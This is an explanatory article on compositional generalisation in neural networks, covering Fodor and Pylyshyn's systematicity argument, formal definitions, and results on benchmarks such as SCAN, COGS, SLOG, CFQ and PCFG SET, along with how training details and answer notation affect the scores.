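# Compositional generalisation in neural networks: why it is hard, how it is measured and what improves it

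## What does it mean for a neural network to compose what it knows?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to learn parts from the combinations seen in training and then handle new combinations of those parts. People do this whenever they understand a new sentence made of familiar words. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks can do it, and machine-learning researchers now test the ability directly.

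Suppose a network learns to turn short English commands into lists of actions. Its training examples include "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump left", each with the correct list. It then receives "jump twice", which was not among them, although both words appeared in training and so did other verbs followed by "twice". If training has given the network something that works as the meaning of "jump" and something that works as the meaning of "twice", it will output two jumps. A reusable part of this sort is called a module, and it may be a word meaning, a rule or a function.

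Ordinary generalisation is easier than compositional generalisation. A new handwritten 7 looks like thousands of 7s in the training set, so even a crude method, such as copying the answer of the most similar training example, gets most digits right. Copying fails on "jump twice" because the most similar training examples are "jump left" and "walk twice", and neither has the right answer. The correct answer combines the action from the first with the repetition from the second.

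### Networks and how they learn

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, and passes on a simple function of the sum. The weights hold everything the network has learned. They start at random values. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the answer. The program then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this with other examples, often millions of times.

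The training loss depends only on the network's outputs. One set of weights might store every training example separately, while another has reusable mechanisms for "jump" and "twice". If both give the correct answers on the training examples, they have the same loss, so any preference for the reusable mechanisms must come from something other than the loss.

Much of the research uses sequence-to-sequence tasks, in which the input and output are both strings of symbols, as in translation. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) gives an example from SCAN, a dataset of artificial commands, in which "look opposite left twice" becomes two left turns, a look, two more left turns and another look.

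Most of this work uses two network designs. One is the recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state that has to carry forward whatever later steps will need. The most common version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that control what the state keeps, discards and passes on, so that information survives over longer stretches. For translation, one LSTM typically reads the input and another writes the output symbol by symbol.

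A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers (a vector) for every symbol. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a mixture of the others, in proportions that depend on what the vectors contain. Information from one word can therefore pass directly into the vector of another word far away. Large language models are mostly transformers with billions of weights, and they learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Neither the LSTM nor the transformer has a place reserved in advance for the meaning of "jump".

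### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

The idea of composing comes from the study of meaning. Under the principle of compositionality, the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes this as a basic presupposition of most current work in semantics. In 1970 the logician Richard Montague made the principle precise by pairing every rule of syntax that joins two expressions with a rule that joins their meanings. For instance, the rule that puts "twice" after a verb is paired with a rule for performing the verb's action two times.

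Machine-learning researchers use the idea more loosely. As Moisio and colleagues note, the mapping a network learns need not be from syntax to meaning, and researchers often assume that a task is compositional without checking in what sense it is. This matters because the principle alone excludes very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1983 proof by Theo Janssen that almost any assignment of meanings to expressions can be made compositional if the rules of syntax can be changed. The principle therefore has content only if there is some limit on what the rules can be.

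Compositionality is a property of a language, while systematicity is a property of its users: someone who can handle some combinations of parts can handle the related ones. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made systematicity central to the debate about networks. They contrasted learning a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. A traveller can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other.

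The pattern does not always hold neatly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people understand "within an hour" and "without a watch", but it is much less clear that they understand "within a watch". Whether combinations are related depends on which words belong to the same category, and this is not always obvious in natural languages. Artificial commands avoid the problem because their designer decides which words behave alike.

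Productivity is the ability to handle combinations longer or deeper than any seen in training. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, give the example of a learner that has seen "A and B" and should be able to handle "A and B and C". Their example of systematicity is a learner that has seen "red" and "car" separately and should be able to handle "red car". A network can have one ability without the other. For example, it might pair every known verb with every known adverb but fail on a command twice as long as any in its training set.

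### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple units. In their view, which they called Classical, thoughts have parts arranged by a syntax, as sentences do, and mental processes depend on that arrangement. Systematicity then needs no further explanation, because if the thought that John loves the girl contains separate parts for John, loving and the girl, a mind that can form it already has what it needs to form the thought that the girl loves John.

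In a connectionist model, as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe it, a node may carry the label "John loves the girl", but the label is there for the human reader, and the node shares no parts with the node for "the girl loves John". Connections between nodes strengthen or weaken with the statistics of experience, so a network's abilities depend on what it happened to encounter. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a network could just as easily infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or handle premises with one, three or five conjuncts but fail with two, four or six. Since we do not find minds with such gaps, they concluded that something must be wrong with connectionism as a theory of how minds are organised.

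Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic. It could implement a Classical machine, or its builder could follow a policy of adding a node for "the girl loves John" whenever there is one for "John loves the girl". They objected that association does nothing to enforce this policy. An explanation of systematicity has to name a mechanism that produces only systematic minds, and the only one they knew of was Classical architecture. Testing a single network for systematicity therefore can neither refute nor establish their argument. Answering it would take an explanation of why networks of some kind, after some kind of training, generally become systematic.

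Fodor and Pylyshyn could have argued from productivity instead, and they thought that argument was sound. But it assumes, as an idealisation, that human linguistic ability has no upper limit. Leading connectionists rejected this assumption, citing how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity needs only the everyday observation that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "The girl loves John".

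The paper *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is no alternative to the Classical view. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the connectionist side, tried to avoid both outcomes by arguing that a pattern of activity spread over many units can have constituents without being a string of symbols. His tensor product representations, for instance, bind a pattern for a word to a pattern for its role.

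Smolensky also held that the representation of a constituent changes with its context, so that the pattern for coffee in "can with coffee" would differ from the one in "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this makes ordinary inference mysterious. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. The objection is strong against a theory that lets meanings change without limit, but weaker against small changes that leave the answers the same. One can measure how large the changes are in a given network. Other researchers have since looked for the missing mechanism in training, for example in meta-learning, where a network practises on many small tasks.

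### A definition with numbers in it

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) define compositional generalisation precisely by comparing the number of combinations a learner has to see with the number it can then handle. They start with *M* modules. A task is a function from inputs to outputs that uses at least one and at most *K* of the modules. A list of *M* numbers gives the strength of each module in the task, with zero for unused modules, and a fixed rule of composition turns the list into the function.

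The family of tasks counts as compositional under two conditions. Different lists must give different functions, so that every module affects the result, and the length of the shortest program that carries out the rule must grow more slowly than exponentially as *K* increases. The second condition excludes families in which each combination has its own unrelated meaning, as in a language made up entirely of idioms like "kick the bucket". Janssen's proof shows that the principle of compositionality alone is not enough and needs a restriction of this kind.

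A network then generalises compositionally if there is a training set that meets two conditions. The number of different tasks in the set must grow more slowly than exponentially in *K*, and weights that reach the lowest possible loss on those tasks must also reach the lowest possible loss over the whole family. The network may see unlimited fresh inputs for each training task, so the definition is about generalising to new tasks. Handling new inputs to an old task, like the new handwritten 7, is ordinary generalisation.

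Several of the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues use 16 modules and at most three per task. There are 560 ways to choose three modules (16 × 15 × 14 ÷ 6), 120 ways to choose two and 16 ways to choose one, which makes 696 possible tasks. In one task family, each module also has one of six strengths, from 0.5 to 1.0, which raises the number of possible tasks to 125,376.

A network could probably store 560 separate tasks without trouble. The difficulty is that a stored task is no help with a combination outside the store, so a learner that works this way has to see every combination, and the number of combinations soon runs away:

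| Modules available | Modules per task | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 560 |
| 32 | 3 | 4,960 |
| 32 | 6 | 906,192 |
| 32 | 12 | 225,792,840 |

In the last three rows, the learner who works with parts still has to learn 32 modules and the rule for combining them. Redhardt and colleagues proved a matching result about network size. In the family of tasks they studied most, each module is a grid of weights, and each task is a small network whose weights are a blend of the chosen grids. A multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of layered network, can approximate all the tasks in such a family to any chosen accuracy. For a fixed accuracy, the number of units it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

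The proof shows that good weights exist, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would have accepted, but not that training finds them. Redhardt and colleagues leave open the question of when it must. Their definition is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn called for in 1988, since it ties success on the training tasks to success on all the others. It is too strict for any experiment to confirm, so in practice they count a network as successful when its outputs account for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the correct answers on held-out tasks.

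### Behaviour and representation

That definition concerns only a network's outputs. A network shows compositional behaviour if it gives correct answers to new combinations of known parts. It has a compositional representation if its internal activity keeps the parts distinct, so that something corresponding to "jump" is present for both "jump left" and "jump twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred representation from behaviour, arguing that people's thoughts have parts because people are systematic.

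Someone might understand a new sentence without composing its meaning from its parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a person who knows what "the kitten sleeps" means and knows that "kitten" and "puppy" are alike in the relevant ways. That person seems able to work out "the puppy sleeps" by swapping one word for a similar one in a familiar sentence. Large language models make the issue practical because they handle new sentences fluently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if nothing inside them turned out to amount to a compositional semantics, they would be a counterexample to the classic arguments from productivity and systematicity.

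A network can also fail to turn compositional representations into compositional behaviour. Redhardt and colleagues gave some of their networks a list of the separate modules as part of the input. Some of these networks still failed on new combinations, and in those the information about the separate modules had faded from the deeper layers. Moisio and colleagues conclude from this and similar findings that compositional representations are necessary for compositional behaviour but not sufficient. The claim that they are not sufficient is well supported, but it is harder to establish that they are necessary, because that depends on how distinct the parts must be to count as parts.

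Researchers agree more about behaviour. McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, surveyed researchers in the field and found that they broadly accepted a single definition of compositional behaviour. Most also thought that models at the time had not achieved it and doubted that scale alone would be enough, but they were split on how to proceed. Behaviour is also much easier to measure, because it requires only a training set, a held-out set of new combinations and a way of marking the answers.

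## How is composition tested in networks trained from scratch?

Researchers usually take all three from a benchmark, a published dataset with a fixed split into training and test examples. A random split mostly measures ordinary generalisation, so a compositional test needs a split that holds out particular combinations for testing.

Most of the networks in this section start from random weights and are trained only on the benchmark's training set. Researchers can therefore list every combination in the training data, which is rarely possible for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Most of the scores are exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are correct in every symbol, so one missing action in a list of forty makes the whole answer wrong.

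### SCAN: turning commands into actions

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) generated SCAN from a small grammar. Its commands use 13 words, and its answers use six actions: walk, run, look, jump, turn left (LTURN) and turn right (RTURN).

| Command | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP, four times over |
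| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left after walk around left | LTURN WALK, four times over, then LTURN LTURN JUMP |

The grammar allows 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of standard recurrent networks on them, varying settings such as the type of unit and the number of layers, and ran each version five times per experiment.

They first split the commands at random, training on 80 per cent and testing on the rest. The best network got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right. One version still got about 93 per cent right when it trained on only 4 per cent of the commands, and about 54 per cent when it trained on 2 per cent. Most of the test commands were new as wholes, so the networks were clearly recombining parts, but those parts were large and familiar. Even when the networks trained on 2 per cent of the commands, every command without "and" or "after"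 that appeared in the test set, alone or as half of a longer command, had also appeared in the training set, eight times on average.

The length split removes some of that help. Training includes every command that needs at most 22 actions, and the test has the 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice". "Jump around left" takes eight actions and "walk opposite right" takes three, so the whole command takes 2 × 8 + 3 × 3 = 25. The training data includes every word of this command, but it has no answer that long and no command that joins an "around ... twice" to an "opposite ... thrice".

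The best network got 20.8 per cent of the test commands right, almost all of them commands that need the shortest action sequences. To test whether it was stopping too early, Lake and Baroni forced it to continue until its answer had the correct length. Accuracy rose to 60.2 per cent overall but was still only 22.8 per cent on commands that need 48 actions, so early stopping was a large part of this network's problem but not all of it.

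The "jump" split is the closest to the question that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. In training, "jump" appears only as a command on its own, repeated so often that it makes up about a tenth of training presentations. The other verbs appear in every kind of command. The networks are then tested on all the longer commands that contain "jump", such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2 per cent right.

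When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left" instead of "jump", the best network scored 90.3 per cent. Both splits restrict the inputs in the same way, but their training outputs differ. A network that never sees "turn left" in a longer command still often writes LTURN, because commands such as "walk left" and "look around left" require it. In the "jump" split, the network writes JUMP only in answer to the single word "jump".

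The networks' internal activity fits this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared the vectors for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The vectors for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, while the closest match for "jump" was "run", at 0.15. Nothing in training had led the network to treat "jump" as another verb, so what it had learned about verbs did not carry over to it.

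Adding longer commands containing "jump" to the training set improved accuracy gradually. With eight such commands in training, accuracy on the others was 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it was 88.4 per cent. A learner that had rules for "twice" and "and" would need far fewer. Even the network that succeeded on "turn left" made strange errors. In one run it handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said we do not find in minds.

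The "jump" split depends on a verb with a very unusual history, so its result might reflect how networks handle rare words more than how they handle composition. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), therefore used words that had all appeared in many commands and held out particular arrangements of them, such as "jump around right". The networks behaved more systematically than before, but the overall conclusion stayed the same. Lake and Baroni also tried a small translation task, in which a network saw "I am daxy" a thousand times with its French translation. Of eight simple variations, it translated only "he is daxy" correctly, failing on others such as "you are daxy".

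### COGS: turning sentences into logical forms

SCAN covers very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wrote a grammar whose sentence types account for 70 to 80 per cent of those in natural English text. The network receives a sentence and has to write its logical form, a notation that states who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the answer is:

`*cake(x4) ; hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

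The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 is the eating and x4 is the cake. The agent is the eater, the theme is what gets eaten, and the asterisk marks a noun preceded by "the".

The training set has 24,155 examples. A separate set of 3,000 sentences of the same kinds measures ordinary test accuracy. The generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases, which fall into two groups.

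Eighteen cases require lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a position where it was never seen. "Hedgehog" occurs in one training sentence, as the subject, and the test has sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog." Many other nouns appear as objects in training, so only this word in this position is new. In another case, "cobra" appears in training only as an agent, and the network has to interpret "The cobra froze". Here the cobra is the theme, because freezing happens to it, and the network has to learn this from how "froze" behaves with other nouns.

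The other three cases require structural generalisation, which means using a known phrase structure in a position where it never appeared in training. In one case, prepositional phrases such as "on the plate" attach only to objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but attach to the subject in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two cases test deeper nesting. One nests prepositional phrases, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table", and the other nests clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Training includes up to two levels of nesting, and the test has three to twelve.

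*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. A network that has stored the pattern for "The baby liked the ..." needs only to put "hedgehog" in the gap. No stored pattern fits "The cake on the table burned", because no training sentence has that structure.

Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two LSTMs, one of which read each sentence in both directions. The scores are percentages, averaged over five runs:

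| Test | Transformer | Two-way LSTM | One-way LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| All 21 generalisation cases | 35 | 16 | 32 |
| Verb seen only in the active, tested in the passive | 99 | 45 | 48 |
| "Hedgehog" from subject to object | 31 | 5 | 18 |
| Prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nesting of clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nesting of prepositional phrases | 0 | 0 | 2 |

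None of this was visible in ordinary test accuracy. The lexical scores also varied widely from case to case and between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, so a single run on COGS is weak evidence.

Kim and Linzen then gave each test word 100 training examples instead of one. The transformer's overall score rose from 35 to 63 per cent, but all the gain came from lexical cases, since the structural cases do not depend on any particular word. A transformer about five times as large did no better on average.

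In the nesting cases, 90 per cent of the errors were answers that ended too soon, much like the errors on SCAN's length split. The networks failed even at three to five levels of nesting, which people can follow in cases of this kind, although people also struggle with deeper nesting.

Because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a network that got all of them right and every structural case wrong would still score 86 per cent overall. Changes in training details brought small transformers to about 95 per cent on the lexical cases and 81 per cent overall, but they still scored zero on all three structural cases. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that almost no models were making progress on the structural cases, and attributes part of the difficulty to the notation of the logical forms.

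### SLOG: more kinds of new structure

COGS has only three structural cases, too few to show whether networks fail on new structures in general or only on those three. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore extended COGS to 17 structural cases, 14 of them new. It sorted the cases into four groups, which *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) lists as six cases on depth of nesting, four on where modifiers attach, one on relative clauses and six on questions such as "What did Emma like that Andrew dusted?"

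A transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1 per cent, and the best transformer pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text reached only 40.6 per cent. All the transformers scored zero on sentences with clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses five or more levels deep. AM-Parser scored highest, at 70.8 per cent. It uses a neural network to label each word with a type and hand-written rules to combine the types. Its advantage comes largely from these rules, which the network did not have to learn.

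In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, Wei (2026) replaced the hand-written rules with learned ones, using a network that repeatedly updates each word's state from that word and its two neighbours. It scored 67.3 per cent overall and 100 per cent on 11 of the 17 cases. The network was not trained entirely from scratch, because its word vectors come from BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text. Wei also chose the 24 grammatical types that the network predicts and used a symbolic parser to supply its training targets. Even with this help, the network scored zero on prepositional phrases attached to subjects, the case in which the first COGS networks had failed.

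Wei's results also show that an average can hide complete success and complete failure within a single case. The system scored 41.4 per cent on questions containing modified nouns. Wei sorted the 1,000 questions into ten grammatical patterns and found that the system got every question right in six of them and every question wrong in the other four. It could answer "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where the question word is the subject. It failed whenever the question word stood for an object of an active verb, as in "What did a mouse award to a girl?"

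### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

In SCAN and COGS, the designers choose which combinations to hold out. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead measured how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ, and used a program to search for splits that maximise this difference. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 English questions. For each one, the network must write a query to retrieve the answer from Freebase, a large database of facts. For "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, the correct query is `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

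A set of 443 rules generates the questions and queries. Keysers and colleagues call each rule an atom and each way of combining them within an example a compound. A good split should have nearly the same atoms in training and test, in nearly the same proportions, but very different compounds. If the atoms differed, a low score might only mean that some of them were unfamiliar.

To compare two sets, let *p* be the share of an atom or compound in the training set and *q* its share in the test set. The similarity of the two sets is the sum, over all atoms or all compounds, of

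`p^α × q^(1−α)`

and the divergence is 1 minus this sum. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. Atom divergence uses α = 0.5 and compound divergence uses α = 0.1.

A tiny split based on an example from Keysers and colleagues shows the calculation. For simplicity, each question has three atoms (a frame, a verb and a film), and the only compounds are pairs of atoms.

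| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Who directed *Inception*? Did Christopher Nolan produce *Goldfinger*? | Who produced *Inception*? Did Christopher Nolan direct *Goldfinger*? |
| Atoms | Who, Did Nolan, direct, produce, *Inception*, *Goldfinger* | the same six |
| Frame and verb | Who + direct, Did Nolan + produce | Who + produce, Did Nolan + direct |
| Frame and film | Who + *Inception*, Did Nolan + *Goldfinger* | the same two |
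| Verb and film | direct + *Inception*, produce + *Goldfinger* | produce + *Inception*, direct + *Goldfinger* |

Each of the six atoms has a frequency of one sixth in both sets, so each contributes one sixth to the sum. The sum is therefore 1, and the atom divergence is 0. Each set has six pairs, but only two occur in both. Those two contribute one sixth each, and the others contribute nothing because *p* or *q* is zero. The sum is one third, so the compound divergence is 0.67.

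Because α is small for compounds, compound divergence depends mostly on whether a test compound occurs in training at all. Suppose two compounds each make up half of the test set, and one of them is missing from training. The divergence is then 0.46. If the missing compound instead makes up 1 per cent of the training set, the divergence falls to 0.13. With α = 0.5, the same change would lower it only from 0.29 to 0.23.

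Keysers and colleagues built three splits of CFQ with compound divergence of about 0.7 and atom divergence of no more than 0.02. They trained an LSTM with attention, a transformer and a Universal Transformer on about 96,000 examples each. All three scored above 97 per cent on a random split. On the high-divergence splits, the LSTM averaged 14.9 per cent, the transformer 17.9 per cent and the Universal Transformer 18.9 per cent. Splits of SCAN made the same way were harder still, with averages between 1.1 and 6.1 per cent. The most common error on CFQ was to leave out part of the question, such as "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

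Between these extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for only 11 to 22 per cent. But divergence does not fully measure difficulty. On one of the three high-divergence splits, the networks scored between 29 and 37 per cent, so they must have done much worse on the other two, even though all three had almost the same divergence. Moisio and colleagues also report 2026 results on training-data diversity that contradict the link between high divergence and low accuracy.

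### PCFG SET: five tests on one task

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Compositionality decomposed* that researchers disagreed about whether networks compose partly because they meant different things by compositionality. They separated five meanings and built a test for each, all based on one artificial task called PCFG SET. The input is a series of operations on strings of symbols, and the output is the resulting string. For example, in "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols to give H G F, "repeat" gives I J I J, and "append" joins the two results into H G F I J I J.

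The systematicity test holds out four pairs of consecutive operations from training, such as "swap" directly followed by "repeat", but each operation still appears in training with other neighbours. In the productivity test, training inputs contain at most eight operations and test inputs contain at least nine.

The substitutivity test gives an operation a second name, such as "repeat_syn" for "repeat", and measures how often the network's answer stays the same when one name replaces the other. In the easier version, both names are common. In the harder version, the new name appears in just 0.1 per cent of training examples, always as the only operation.

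In the localism test, the network works through an expression in stages, starting with the innermost operation. Given "echo append C , prepend B , A", it first works out "prepend B , A", which is A B. Its answer replaces that part of the expression, and the process continues until it reaches C A B B ("echo" repeats the last symbol). The score is how often the final answer matches the one the network gives when it receives the whole expression at once.

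The overgeneralisation test adds a few exceptions to the training data. Under the rules, "echo remove_first A , B C" should give B C C, but the training data gives A B C. A network that has learned the rules should at first answer B C C even though it is trained on A B C, much as children say "goed" before they learn "went". The score is the highest share of exceptions for which the network follows the rules at any one point in training.

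Hupkes and colleagues tested an LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the input by combining neighbouring symbols. The scores are percentages:

| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, both names common | 80 | 95 | 98 |
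| Substitutivity, new name rare | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Localism | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 68 | 79 | 88 |

Only the first three rows measure accuracy. The substitutivity and localism rows measure whether a network's two answers match, so two identical wrong answers count as a success. A network can also pass the substitutivity test by getting both answers right, without treating the two names as equivalent. Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked separately at the pairs in which at least one answer was wrong. With the rare name, even the transformer's answers matched in only 34 per cent of these pairs.

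The systematicity result is surprising because the ordinary test set already requires a network to combine operations. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned some frequent pairs of operations as single units, which doesn't help with pairs missing from training. The localism errors support this. In training, no operation had been applied directly to a string of more than five symbols, and many of the errors occurred when working in stages required it. The LSTM could apply the operations almost perfectly to five symbols but not at all to six, so it had not learned operations such as "reverse" in a form that works on strings of any length.

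These results depend on the networks' settings as well as their architectures. Hupkes and colleagues took their settings from earlier work without searching for better ones, and they warn against reading the scores as general claims about LSTMs, convolutional networks or transformers.

### What each benchmark isolates

The benchmarks differ in how precisely they locate a failure:

| Test | What is new | What else could cause a failure |
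|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" split | one verb in longer commands | too little evidence that "jump" behaves like other verbs |
| SCAN, length split | longer answers | stopping too early |
| COGS, lexical cases | a word in a new position | learning a word from a single example |
| COGS and SLOG, structural cases | a phrase structure in a new position, or deeper nesting | the notation of the logical form, and length in the nesting cases |
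| CFQ, high-divergence splits | many combinations at once | longer test examples, to a small extent |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | four pairs of operations | slightly less practice with those operations |

CFQ gives the broadest measure but the least specific diagnosis. Kim and Linzen object that its splits need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, whereas each COGS case tests clearly described combinations that never occur in training. But a designer who picks cases by hand may miss the ones that matter. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) notes as a further advantage that COGS, unlike SCAN and CFQ, keeps unlimited nesting separate from other kinds of generalisation.

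### Small networks in 2025 and 2026

Later changes to training details have raised several of the first scores. On SCAN, specialised networks had made large gains on most splits by 2020, though Kim and Linzen noted that progress on the length split remained minimal. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already argued that a good SCAN score does not necessarily show strong generalisation. By 2026 researchers were also using SCAN for controlled experiments. Moisio and colleagues, for example, generated more than a hundred variants to study how training data affects the result.

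Moisio and colleagues found in 2026 that adding more kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training data helps small transformers handle prepositional phrases in subjects, where the first networks had scored zero. This supports their view that the difficulty comes from the training data rather than the transformer design. SLOG remains difficult. Wei's system scored 67.3 per cent on it in 2026, slightly below the 70.8 per cent that AM-Parser reached in 2023, and both systems depend on grammatical types chosen by their designers.

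## When does a test score mislead?

A benchmark score depends on the network's ability to compose, but also on the training procedure, the notation of the answers and the choice of training examples. Any of these last three can lower the score of a network that could have learned the parts. A score can also be too high if test combinations that look new have answers the network already knows.

### Training details

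Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, took transformers with poor published scores and changed mainly three things: how the network encodes the position of each symbol, how large those position codes are, and when training stops. The table gives the earlier scores and their best new ones, in per cent:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, generalisation set | 35 | 81 |
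| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72 | 96 |
| PCFG SET, productivity | 50 | 85 |
| SCAN, training answers of at most 26 actions | 0 | 100 |
| CFQ, high-divergence splits | 19 | 20 |

The best PCFG SET and SCAN scores come from a Universal Transformer, which uses the same weights in every layer, so an operation it has learned is available at every step. Standard transformers also improved sharply on PCFG SET just from longer training. After about 237 passes through the data instead of 25, they reached 87 per cent for systematicity and 65 per cent for productivity.

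On COGS, the decision about when to stop training made a large difference to the score. Kim and Linzen used early stopping, the common practice of ending training once results on a validation set stop improving. Their validation sentences were of the same kinds as the training sentences. A network soon gets nearly all of these right, but its accuracy on new combinations may still be rising. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 35 to 65 per cent. With early stopping on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy to 2.5 per cent.

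Many transformers add a vector for a word's position to the vector for the word itself, and if one is much larger, it can obscure the other. Three ways of setting the vectors' sizes gave 62, 78 and 80 per cent on COGS. All three gave 100 per cent on the ordinary validation set, so nobody could have found the difference from the validation scores alone.

The third change replaced absolute positions (first symbol, second symbol) with relative ones, which encode how far apart two symbols are. With absolute positions, a network tends to end its answers where training answers ended. On SCAN with training answers of up to 26 actions, relative positions raised the standard transformer's score from 30 to 72 per cent and the Universal Transformer's from 21 to 100. But with the original limit of 22 actions, both reached only 20 per cent. At that limit, 80 per cent of the test commands also need combinations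 that are missing from training. The original length split therefore tests both longer answers and new combinations, and relative positions helped only with length.

These results show that several well-known low scores were weak evidence about the transformer architecture itself. Some of the difficulty remains, since scores on CFQ barely changed and the gains on COGS were all in lexical cases.

### The notation of the answers

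*ReCOGS*, by Wu, Manning and Potts, keeps the meanings in COGS but changes how the logical forms express them. COGS writes each variable as an x, an underscore and a number, and the first two carry no information. When names were tested as objects, removing these two symbols raised a transformer's accuracy from 74 to 92 per cent on names that had appeared in training only as subjects, and from 62 to 81 per cent on names that had appeared only as single words. The paper suggests that the original format inclines a network to write x even where a name belongs, because in the training answers a comma comes before x 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times.

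Numbering also interferes with the nesting cases. Sentences with deeper nesting are longer, so some of their words have position numbers that never appeared in training. The network's vectors for those numbers still hold their random starting values. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables, which added length without deepening the nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples in training, their small networks far surpassed the best published results on both nesting cases, so most of the earlier failure was due to length.

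Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects was harder to improve. In "The cake on the table burned", the modified noun has the number 1 and the clause for "on" comes first after the semicolon, neither of which happens in the training data. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of their sentences and inserted the filler word "um", so that modified nouns took a wider range of numbers. The transformer's accuracy rose from 0 to 20.5 per cent.

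Wu and colleagues got a much larger gain by adding phrases such as "painting the spaceship" in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". Accuracy rose to 24.7 per cent when these phrases had their own notation, and to 82.7 per cent when they shared the notation of prepositional phrases. They concluded that variable naming explained most of the original failure.

Moisio and colleagues dispute this. With the shared notation, "painting" behaves like one more preposition, so the training data does in effect contain prepositional phrases in subjects, and the structural test has become a lexical one. Even with separate notation, the new phrases add a kind of noun phrase as well as shifting the numbers. To separate the two effects, they put the phrases only in subjects, which shifts the numbers just as well. Accuracy was 0.2 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when the phrases were in both subjects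 and objects. The 20.5 per cent from filler words and reordering is therefore the better estimate of how much of the network's ability the notation alone was hiding.

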